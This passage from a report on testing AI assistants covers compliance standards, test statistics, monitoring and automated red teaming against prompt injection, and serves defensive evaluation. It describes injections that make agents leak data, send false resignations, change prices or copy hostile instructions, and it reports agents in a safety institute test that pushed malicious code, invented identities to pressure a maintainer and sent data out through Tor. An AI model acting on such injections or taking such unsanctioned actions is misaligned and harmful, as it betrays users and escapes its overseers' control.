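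OpenAI's decision is encouraging because it cancelled a release planned for the following month, even though it described the product as state of the art in several fields. But it confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Outsiders rarely learn how many candidates a developer rejects, or how narrowly the others pass, so one public refusal is weak evidence of how strict the test usually is.

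### Who declares the pass

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer's own staff can stop a launch. Internal testers also see the system first, know its weak points and can work on a repair the same day. But their employer loses money when they block a launch. Everyone named as an author on the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper works at Anthropic, and the outside discovery that counts most against the third system appears in a footnote.

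Paying outside testers helps most when they are paid for the failures they find. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. If a good one takes 50 hours, the top prize pays $520 an hour. Anthropic recognised that the bounty would become less informative if jailbreaks sold for more on the black market, because the best attackers would sell theirs there. A firm on a fixed fee earns the same amount whatever it finds, and it may hope that a favourable report will bring another contract. The company with the office assistant could pay a basic fee plus a bonus for each confirmed breach.

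Government institutes have no product to sell, can compare systems from rival developers, and may have experts whom few companies could hire. But they usually depend on developers for early access. The GPT-5.5 test shows how a technical problem with the version they receive can leave the most important question unanswered. More of this testing is likely in the United States. After Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced closer work with the government on pre-release tests, as well as a shared scale for jailbreak severity.

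A government institute won't test an office assistant for a company of 400 people. The company can use the institute's published findings to choose a model, but it has to arrange its own test of the assistant's mail tool and permissions. The outside testers should send their full report directly to the head of IT, before the project team can edit it, and should be free to write "not verified" beside any repair they could not retest. If the head of IT launches anyway and writes down a reason for each of those entries, the next tester will know where to begin.

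## Testing for compliance

A client that wants evidence about its files did not see the office assistant being tested, so the test record has to let an outside reader trace each requirement to its evidence.

Suppose the client's contract says that nobody outside its project team may obtain its files through the assistant. The record for that clause might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
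| Requirement | Clause 7.2 of the contract |
| Version tested | Model, instructions, filters and permissions as they stood on 3 November |
| Test | 600 requests from staff on other projects and 600 emails from outside |
| Passing mark | Nobody obtains any part of a file |
| First result | One employee obtained an excerpt from a badly set folder |
| Repair | Folder permission corrected on 10 November |
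| Retest | All 1,200 attempts repeated, with no successes |
| Evidence | Text of each attempt, search and mail logs, the tester's name and signature |

The client learns more from this than from the word "passed". It can see that the assistant failed at first. It can also calculate that, if the attempts were independent, 600 without a success put the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.5% for each type of attacker.

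The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, recommends a similar chain of evidence for banks and insurers. It made the recommendation in its July 2026 response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC advises keeping the inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, permissions and human approvals behind each action. It warns against relying on the reasoning a model displays, because this may not match the steps the model took.

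Outsiders also want to know who did the testing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, and for an independent audit at least every 12 months. Buyers who can't judge such specialists can turn to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project, which publishes criteria for comparing red-teaming firms, or to Singapore's accreditation of these firms.

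With a fixed interval, the client doesn't have to ask whether a new test is due, but the interval isn't enough alone. AIUC also wants a reassessment after any change that could affect the risk, such as a new model, tool, data source or permission. This reassessment can cover only the affected parts if the company can show that the rest is unchanged.

### Rules about tests, processes and results

Some compliance rules require a company to test its system but don't specify a result the test must achieve. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, has such a requirement. A company must carry out a security assessment, such as red teaming or a penetration test, before it deploys a new model or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. It must then take whatever measures it considers necessary. If the red team broke into the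 assistant on every attempt, that alone would not breach the requirement.

A standard's wording can decide whether a test is compulsory. Under *Statement 28* of the Australian government's standard for AI, agencies "must" test their safety measures, including with incorrect or harmful inputs, but only "should" carry out red teaming. An agency could therefore meet every compulsory part without hiring anyone to attack the system creatively.

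Other rules require a company to have a procedure for managing risk and to follow it. These rules can cover risks that no test designer thought of, and they don't go out of date when attackers change their methods. But an assessor can verify compliance entirely from documents, without testing the system.

A rule that requires a particular score is the easiest kind to enforce, since anyone can see whether a system scored 90%. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because the score is useful only if the test resembles the danger. Many existing rules combine approaches. For example, a rule may require a test and describe how to manage its findings, but let the company set the passing mark.

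### Guidance from NIST and ETSI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is mostly about process. It calls for organisations to evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, and to involve independent assessors, or at least people who were not the system's front-line developers. Its 2024 companion profile for generative AI suggests red teaming against prompt injection and several other attacks. Neither document specifies how many attacks to run or how many may succeed. The more recent draft on benchmark evaluations explains how to run and report a test but doesn't set a passing mark either.

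All of this guidance is voluntary. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework offers no direct route to a certificate. The same is true of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published in draft in 2025, which covers the overlap between cybersecurity and AI. A supplier that claims to be "NIST compliant" may therefore mean only that it has compared its own procedures with the framework.

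A company can be certified to ISO 42001, an international standard, but the certificate covers the management system around its AI. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* groups the standard with the NIST framework as a source of governance and management structures. The office assistant's owner could hold the certificate without knowing what share of hostile emails gets through.

ETSI's European standard is more specific about testing. Developers must test a system as part of a security assessment before they release it, and the organisation that operates it must test it again before deployment. The company in the example therefore can't leave all the testing to the supplier of its model. The standard also recommends using independent testers with relevant skills and passing the developer's findings on to the operator. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so a company that tested the assistant, found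 serious weaknesses and launched anyway would have met the duty to test, though it might have broken other parts of the standard.

### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that this includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. The article doesn't specify what result a model must achieve. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

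The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories agree to:

- test with methods strong enough to match what realistic attackers could do
- test whether their safeguards work, as well as how dangerous the model is
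- give qualified evaluators adequate access, computing power and time
- bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable
- send the EU's AI Office a report of the results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

Signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk and so decide what counts as a pass, much as laboratories do under their own frameworks. Under the code, though, a regulator can question the company's reasoning, and the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the documents don't settle the matter. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Companies that haven't signed still have the duties in Article 55, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

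Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. These systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. The article mentions poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but an email that redirects an assistant fits the general description.

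Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that Article 15 requires organisations to demonstrate that their systems withstand real attack conditions, and that governance documents can't satisfy it. Synack sells security testing, so it benefits from this reading. Article 15 requires resilience and "appropriate" technical measures, but it doesn't prescribe a red-team exercise. Article 9 supports Synack's case better, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A provider that claimed resilience without attacking its system would struggle to explain what its thresholds measured. But the provider chooses those thresholds, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems it also carries out the conformity assessment. It must keep the technical documentation, including signed test reports, for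 ten years.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (discussed in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) amended the Act and came into force six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the rules to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS), and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm VdA.

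| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 55, models released since 2 August 2025 | Applies, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55, models released earlier | Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Article 15, stand-alone high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, high-risk AI in products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

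Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

At present, neither article requires the company in the example to attack its office assistant. Article 55 applies to the model's developer, and an assistant that summarises and sends mail is probably not a high-risk system. It would become one if the personnel department used it to rank job applicants, and the company would then need to be ready by December 2027. The EU's data protection law already calls for regular testing, where appropriate, of the measures that protect personal data.

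### China's 90% pass rate

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to disclosing trade secrets. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The "T" means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but the standard supports the registration of public AI services, so a provider that has to register has a strong reason to follow it.

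The pass rate comes from an earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The sample sizes in the table are minimums.

| | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Sample that people check | 1,000 questions | 1,000 questions |
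| Sample that software checks | 1,000 with keywords and 1,000 with a classifier | 1,000 with keywords, classifiers or similar tools |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, with at least 95% refused | 300, with at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, with at most 5% refused | 300, with at most 5% refused |
| Status of the sample sizes | Requirements | Reference methods in an appendix |

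As the last row shows, the new standard keeps the 90% mark in its main text but moves the sample sizes to an appendix labelled "for Reference". A provider that tested fewer questions would have a better chance of passing by luck.

A test of 1,000 questions is fairly precise. If 90% of the answers are acceptable, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. A service with a true rate of 89% would pass about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 88% would pass about 3% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, a provider could have no more than 84 unacceptable answers, while the standard allows 100.

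The refusal tests are less precise because they are smaller. If a model wrongly refuses 15 of 300 legitimate questions, it just meets the 5% limit, but its true rate of false refusals could be from about 3% to 8%. Still, testing for both missed and false refusals is a strength of the Chinese approach, since a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

The questions are a larger source of doubt than the sample size. The provider draws the sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions that it builds itself and should update every month. The standard also suggests optimising a model using a bank of risky questions to make it safer. If a provider used the same questions in the assessment, the 90% would mean little.

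As with Litmus, the overall rate can hide a weak category. The question bank needs only 20 questions each on trade secrets, privacy and personal information, which is 60 in 2,000, or about 30 in a sample of 1,000. A model could fail all of them and still score 97%.

Most of these tests check a model's answers to questions, and few check what an attacker can make it do. Providers must monitor inputs for injection attacks, but the assessor checks this by reading documents and logs, and no part of the assessment measures how many attacks succeed. A 90% score would therefore be almost irrelevant for the office assistant, where the main danger is a hostile email. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The drafters' English title uses "security", but the translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about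 preventing accidents and unforeseen problems.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a voluntary certificate for a specific AI agent, launched in 2025. The text of the standard that AIUC released in July 2026 is much closer to a security test than the Chinese one. It requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for:

- harmful answers
- answers outside the agent's job
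- invented facts
- tool calls that take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information
- any other serious risk on the list drawn up for that agent.

A separate requirement covers adversarial attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the accompanying controls call for these tests every quarter as well.

An accredited audit firm checks the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and decides whether to issue the certificate. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British standards body, also carries out these audits. Fin, which makes AI customer service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months but becomes invalid if the quarterly tests stop.

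None of AIUC-1's requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. A company would instead fail for lacking a mandatory safeguard, the evidence for it or a required test. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes a process in which AIUC identifies gaps, helps the company close them and then runs the attacks before the audit. Fin's guide adds that companies address the weaknesses found in the technical tests before the final report. These repairs improve security, but they also mean that two certified agents may have performed very differently when AIUC first attacked them.

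The test results can be more informative than the certificate. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced along with its insurance cover that its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even if no test in a category found a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.7%, and higher if many of the tests were variations on one attack. That would satisfy many buyers of a customer service agent, but not the owner of the office assistant, who needed a rate of 0.2% or less even with a second safeguard on the mail server.

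Some important safeguards are optional. The standard requires limits on what tools an agent can use, but treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplementary control. An office assistant that sent contracts to new addresses without asking anyone could therefore qualify, provided its other controls were adequate. The client would have to read the audit report to learn that the assistant didn't ask for approval.

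Zeltser raises three further concerns. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier has a good deal of freedom to decide which product and tools to include. The supplier also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

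AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, but the incentive applies only to losses AIUC would have to pay for. If the policy excluded a kind of harm, capped the payment or covered the supplier but not the client, the client could suffer a large loss that cost AIUC little. The argument also depends on AIUC, rather than another insurer, bearing most of the risk. A client who finds this argument persuasive should ask to see the policy.

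### Compliant but exploitable

An office assistant could meet most of these rules and still forward a confidential contract to a stranger. Its owner could commission a red team every year, document the findings, follow a recognised risk process and score 97% on a set of questions about content, but none of this would stop an attacker who had found one email that worked.

Critics of compliance testing also worry that it takes time away from looking for flaws. If a company has 20 tester-days and spends 12 of them matching evidence to clauses, it has only eight left. Market pressure can then make the testing shallower. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on a supplier's general security controls, and that the same pressure could affect AIUC-1.

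A popular certificate also creates a risk that hundreds of suppliers will pass the same tests and share a weakness those tests miss. AIUC warns that relying on a few testing firms or methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence", although it would profit from becoming one of those few firms.

Defenders of compliance reply that it ensures a minimum of testing and leaves a record. Many companies would do no security testing if no customer or regulator asked for it. If a rule makes them hire a competent attacker once a year, the attacker will find at least some flaws, probably including the easy ones that unskilled attackers would use. Fin's claim for AIUC-1 is more modest: it calls the standard a signal of trust and says it does not guarantee a safe agent.

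The claim that compliance testing leaves a useful record is convincing. Under TC260-003, the assessor has to mark each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and give evidence or reasons. When a company assesses itself, its legal representative has to sign the report, along with the people responsible for the safety assessment and its legal aspects. These rules make a false statement riskier for the person who signs it, though they don't stop attacks. The record also gives investigators a starting point after an incident, because it shows which version the testers attacked, which attacks they tried and who accepted the remaining risk.

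Only some compliance rules guarantee a minimum level of security. A process rule guarantees a minimum of organisation, and a content test guarantees a minimum standard of answers. Neither guarantees a minimum level of resistance to hostile email unless it requires someone to send the assistant hostile email and report how often the attacks work. Even when a rule requires this, the results can go out of date. Fieldguide, which holds the AIUC-1 certificate, admits in *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit* that a pass from twelve months ago "says very little" about the system in use today.

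Compliance is more useful to the client when the contract states the result the client needs. The clause could name the forbidden outcome, the attacker, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable upper limit, and give the client the right to see every failure. A client with 200 suppliers can't negotiate this with each of them. It could accept a certificate from the suppliers that handle its catering orders and travel bookings, and run its own tests only on the ten or so that can read its contracts.

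## Testing while the system is in use

Once the office assistant is live, the security team needs to keep attacking it on purpose (repeated testing) and to watch real traffic for signs of trouble (monitoring). Monitoring is needed because tests can't reproduce everything that 400 employees and their correspondents do. But it can't reveal a weakness that nobody has tried to exploit, so the team also has to keep testing.

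### What testing and monitoring each miss

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

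Tests may also become less realistic as models improve. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a news report by 鲍 on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reports that OpenAI has found more intelligent models to be better at recognising tests. These models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A model that treats a task as a possible test might act more carefully than it would with real mail.

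Monitoring avoids this problem because the traffic is real, but attacks are hard to spot among the harmless messages. On the earlier assumptions, the office assistant reads 20,000 emails each working day, and two of them are hostile. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails would raise about 200 false alarms a day and catch at most two attacks. The team would probably do better to watch for rare actions, such as sending a document to an address that nobody in the company has used before. Even then, some attacks could go unnoticed, so a week without alarms wouldn't prove that there had been none.

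A test attack can show whether the monitoring works. OWASP AI Exchange allows a system to pass even if an attack succeeds, provided the attack raises an alert and the response is fast enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. An alert after ten minutes is too late if the attacker has already stolen a contract, but it might be soon enough if the attacker needs several days to collect documents. The guide also tells testers to check whether an attack can make an agent suppress or alter its own logs, because the security team would then be relying on records the attacker controls.

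### What should trigger a retest

IMDA names three occasions for retesting: scheduled reviews, user feedback and significant changes to the application. It counts a new model or a new connection to another system as a significant change. The table lists these two changes separately because they call for different tests, and it adds newly published attacks as another occasion for retesting.

| Event | Size of the retest | Example for the office assistant |
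|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A small, targeted part of the original tests | 100 known attacks every week |
| User feedback | New cases for whatever the original tests left out | Summaries that reveal confidential file names |
| Significant change to the application | All the original tests | The developers rewrite the instructions |
| Supplier's model update | All the original tests on the old and new models, including legitimate requests | The same attacks on both models before the switch |
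| New tool | All the original tests, plus new scenarios for the tool | Hostile text in shared files, once the assistant can edit them |
| Newly published attack | The attack and many variations, each repeated | Reworded versions sent by email within days |

IMDA recommends repeating the same benchmarks when a system changes significantly. This makes the results easy to compare, but the old cases can't test a tool added after they were written. A company that adds a tool would therefore also need new scenarios for it.

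A supplier's update warrants a full retest because a newer model can do worse than its predecessor, as Fable 5.1 did. So does a switch to a cheaper model. 鲍 reports that GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users, scored 95.80% in OpenAI's indirect injection tests. If the tests are comparable, about one attack in 24 succeeds against Luna, compared with one in 480 against GPT-6 Astra.

The frequency of scheduled reviews should depend on how quickly the system's use changes, though a contract or certificate may set a minimum. IMDA suggests more frequent reviews where safety depends on recent information, such as clinical guidance. User complaints can also supply test cases. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the October update, has a section on performance in cases that users flagged.

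Some changes happen without any announcement, such as when people move to other teams, managers restrict folders or staff delete old files. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to check that a deleted or restricted document also disappears from the search index and from any temporary copies. The company could test this every month by withdrawing a test account's access to an invented salary file, then using that account to ask the assistant for the file's contents.

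Employees' habits change too. Someone who has approved 300 harmless messages may approve the next without reading it. The guide suggests testing whether urgency, confusion or fatigue can lead human reviewers to approve a harmful action they would normally stop. A test in the first week could miss this weakness because employees are still reading every message.

### How quickly repeated tests find a flaw

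Suppose a flaw appears at a random moment, the team tests every *T* days, and each test finds the flaw with probability *d*, whatever happened in earlier tests. The next test comes *T*/2 days later on average. Finding the flaw takes 1/*d* tests on average, so after that next test the team must wait for another (1/*d* − 1) intervals:

mean time to detection = *T*/2 + *T* × (1/*d* − 1) = *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

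A test run every 90 days that has a 60% chance of finding a flaw each time takes 105 days on average to find it. A weekly test with only a 30% chance takes about 20 days. If 500 hostile emails arrive each year, about 144 will arrive before the quarterly test finds the flaw, compared with about 27 for the weekly test.

Even a perfect quarterly test takes 45 days on average to find the flaw, because the flaw goes undetected until the next test. The weekly test would match the imperfect quarterly test's 105 days if each run had only a 6.5% chance of finding the flaw. Under these assumptions, a small automated test every week is far better than a thorough one every quarter, and it may cost less.

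The main weakness of this calculation is its assumption that every test has an independent chance of finding the flaw. That assumption holds when the team already has the right attack but the attack works only occasionally. For example, if an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the team tries it 18 times a week, the team has about a 30% chance of seeing it succeed in any given week.

But *d* could also be 0.3 because the test suite contains attacks for only 30% of possible flaws. The suite would then find those flaws at the next test, after 3.5 days on average, and never find the other 70%, although the formula would predict that a year of weekly tests finds nearly everything. A fixed suite that misses a flaw once will probably keep missing it, so the company also needs people or programs that try new attacks.

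### Old attacks on a new Gemini model

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a fixed set of tests can mislead. Their team at Google DeepMind continuously runs an automated attack system against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The tests they describe place indirect injections in emails or calendar entries to try to make Gemini send a user's private information to the attacker.

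In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. When the attack system developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one in a calendar scenario succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations, and the best one in an email scenario succeeded in 53.6%.

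The 18% is an average over a stored collection and the 94.6% comes from the best attack in one scenario, so the difference exaggerates the effect. Still, Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance. Google had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool, which may partly explain why the model did worse in the calendar scenario. A company that gives its assistant a new tool should not assume that the model's existing resistance will carry over.

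A good test suite keeps its old attacks for comparison and adds attacks developed against the current version of the system. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences with three attack methods. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks developed without the defence did better than attacks developed against it. They suspect that some defences gave the attacking program poor feedback without making the model much safer.

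### Detecting a worsening

An assistant can pass a routine retest if its security has not become meaningfully worse and it still meets the passing mark used at launch. The number of attacks needed for the test depends on how small a decline the team wants to detect.

Suppose the suite's success rate is 2% and the team wants to know if it rises to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of attempts on each version is:

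*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old success rate and *p*₂ is the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 1,140 attempts per version, and it depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Rise in success rate | Attempts per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
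| 2% to 8% | 200 |

With 100 attempts per version, the team would detect a rise in the success rate from 2% to 4% only about 12% of the time. If it defined a pass as "no statistically significant difference", it could pass almost any update by running a small test. It should instead set the number of attempts beforehand, or require the upper confidence limit on the increase to stay below two percentage points.

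The attempts can include repeats of the same scenarios, because the team wants to know whether the assistant has become worse on this suite. Running 57 scenarios 20 times each would give 1,140 attempts, but the result would not apply to attacks outside the suite. The team should test the old model before the supplier withdraws it. Saved results are a good substitute only if the judge, filters and other settings have stayed the same.

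When attacks rarely succeed, it is harder to detect that a new version is less secure. If attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, detecting a rise to 0.4% takes about 11,700 attempts per version. The company could also compare the versions on a test copy with its filters off, where more attacks succeed and a weaker model is easier to spot. It would still need to test with the filters on, since they might block the additional attacks that the new model lets through.

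### False alarms from daily checks

A team that tracks many measures will often get false alarms by chance. Suppose it tracks 20 independent measures, such as success rates for different kinds of attack, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm on any day. The chance of at least one false alarm each day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the average is one a day.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real problems harder to detect. If each measure had a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the team would get about one false alarm every 100 days. But detecting a rise from 2% to 4% with 80% power would take about 2,700 attempts per version instead of 1,140.

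Another option is to repeat the test after an alarm and act only if the new result confirms it. If the tests are independent, this cuts false alarms from one a day to one every 20 days, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real worsening from 80% to 64% when each test has 80% power. The team shouldn't wait for confirmation if a log shows that a real document has left the company, because one confirmed leak is enough reason to act whether or not the rate has changed.

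### Automated red teaming at OpenAI and Google

Companies can now run programs that look for new attacks on products already in use. According to Google DeepMind (2025), one reason to automate this search is that models are developed too quickly for manual searching to keep up.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the search for attacks that led to a December update to the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent can view web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The model proposes an attack, receives a simulation of how the browser agent would respond, and revises the attack several times. The attacking model can also see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders.

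The attacker found a new class of prompt injections and strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The company's office assistant would face a similar risk, and a test that checked only for leaked documents would miss a false resignation.

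OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor to these early attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models at the same time, so that each side had to improve as the other did. In one comparison, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers succeeded in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, which makes the result more convincing, though GPT-5.1 was already an old model.

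OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that manages a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the live agent. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is better evidence about a deployed system than a benchmark score, because the attacks had to work on the live agent. It also shows that practising on a copy can prepare an attacker for the live system.

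In June, OpenAI's GPT-Red found prompt injections that make an agent copy the hostile instructions into its own emails or files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and that the company's published examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents infecting each other. If such a chain were possible, the instructions in one hostile email could spread between companies whose assistants read each other's replies.

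OpenAI published the finding on 25 September, 90 days after the discovery. A company that tested only for published attacks could not have tested for it during that time. The office assistant's testers should now check outgoing messages for copied instructions as well as confidential documents.

### From finding to fix

Some vulnerabilities can be fixed in hours, but others require a new model. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google handles attacks on the AI features of products such as Gmail and Docs. Reports come from human and automated red teaming, outside researchers and published attacks. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, classify its method and effect, and assign someone to deal with it.

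The quickest fixes are changes to settings, such as requiring a user's confirmation or preventing the assistant from using two tools in sequence. These can block an attack while slower work continues. Google also generates variations on each new attack, using some to retrain its detection models and keeping the rest to test those models. It then runs simulated attacks on several products with and without the improved defence.

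This comparison shows whether the defence helped, which a single success rate after the repair would not. But the training and test variations come from the same catalogue of known attacks, so a good result is only weak evidence that the defence would stop a completely new class of attack. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates.

Shi and colleagues tested defences in combination. In the calendar scenario, placing a warning not to reveal private information after the untrusted text reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the new training. In that scenario, the warning seems to have mattered much more than the training. The warning could also stop a user from sharing private information on purpose, so the office assistant's owner would have to check that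 employees could still send contracts to their own clients.

OpenAI used the attacks on Atlas to improve the safeguards around the agent and to train a new version of it, which it released to all users. OpenAI says it can also copy the methods of real attackers and feed them into the same process. The announcement doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the update. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

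An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection that succeeded in at least 95% of attempts against GPT-5.1, but in less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has used such automated attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.3. It also tested whether the training had made GPT-5.6 refuse more legitimate requests and found no loss of normal abilities.

These repairs protect users only once the new model or setting reaches the product they use. A company that rents an older model may have to ask the supplier for the fix, or restrict a tool until it can upgrade. The company can often limit the damage in the meantime. For example, Cross recommends requiring human approval before an agent sends messages in bulk or overwrites shared files. This could slow a self-copying injection even if the model remained vulnerable.

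### Bug bounties as continuing tests

An open bug bounty, unlike a quarterly red team, lets outsiders report a flaw on any day, and they can try ideas that the product's own testers missed. Google pays researchers who find new indirect prompt injections in its AI products. According to Gavish, Google also invites some of them to live hacking events where they attack unreleased features.

Other bounties have a closing date. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology safety questions. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July. The bounty covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, so it provided little direct evidence about the same model in a customer's own application.

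A lack of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part and how long they tried. If only the first winner gets a reward, the others have less reason to continue after somebody claims it. The organisation should also have enough staff to check reports quickly, or several researchers may spend weeks finding a flaw it already knows about.

The company with the office assistant is too small to attract many outside researchers, but it could offer its own employees $200 for each new attack. They would need written permission and a dummy mailbox, so that nobody attacks a colleague's real mail. If a payroll clerk extracted a fake contract from that mailbox, the security team could add the attack to its weekly suite and ask a specialist to look for variations. The company could learn about a weakness from someone who uses the assistant every day, for much less than another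 red team would cost.

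## Testing after an incident

Unlike other testers, a team investigating a stolen contract starts with an attack that has already worked on the real system. It also has less time, because the attacker can send the same email again tomorrow. The team usually has to switch off part of the system before it knows the cause, then learn enough about the cause to restore it.

### Containing the attack and finding its extent

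In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had to do this with its own test systems. It was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

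Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A team that studied only the run that triggered the alarm would have missed this.
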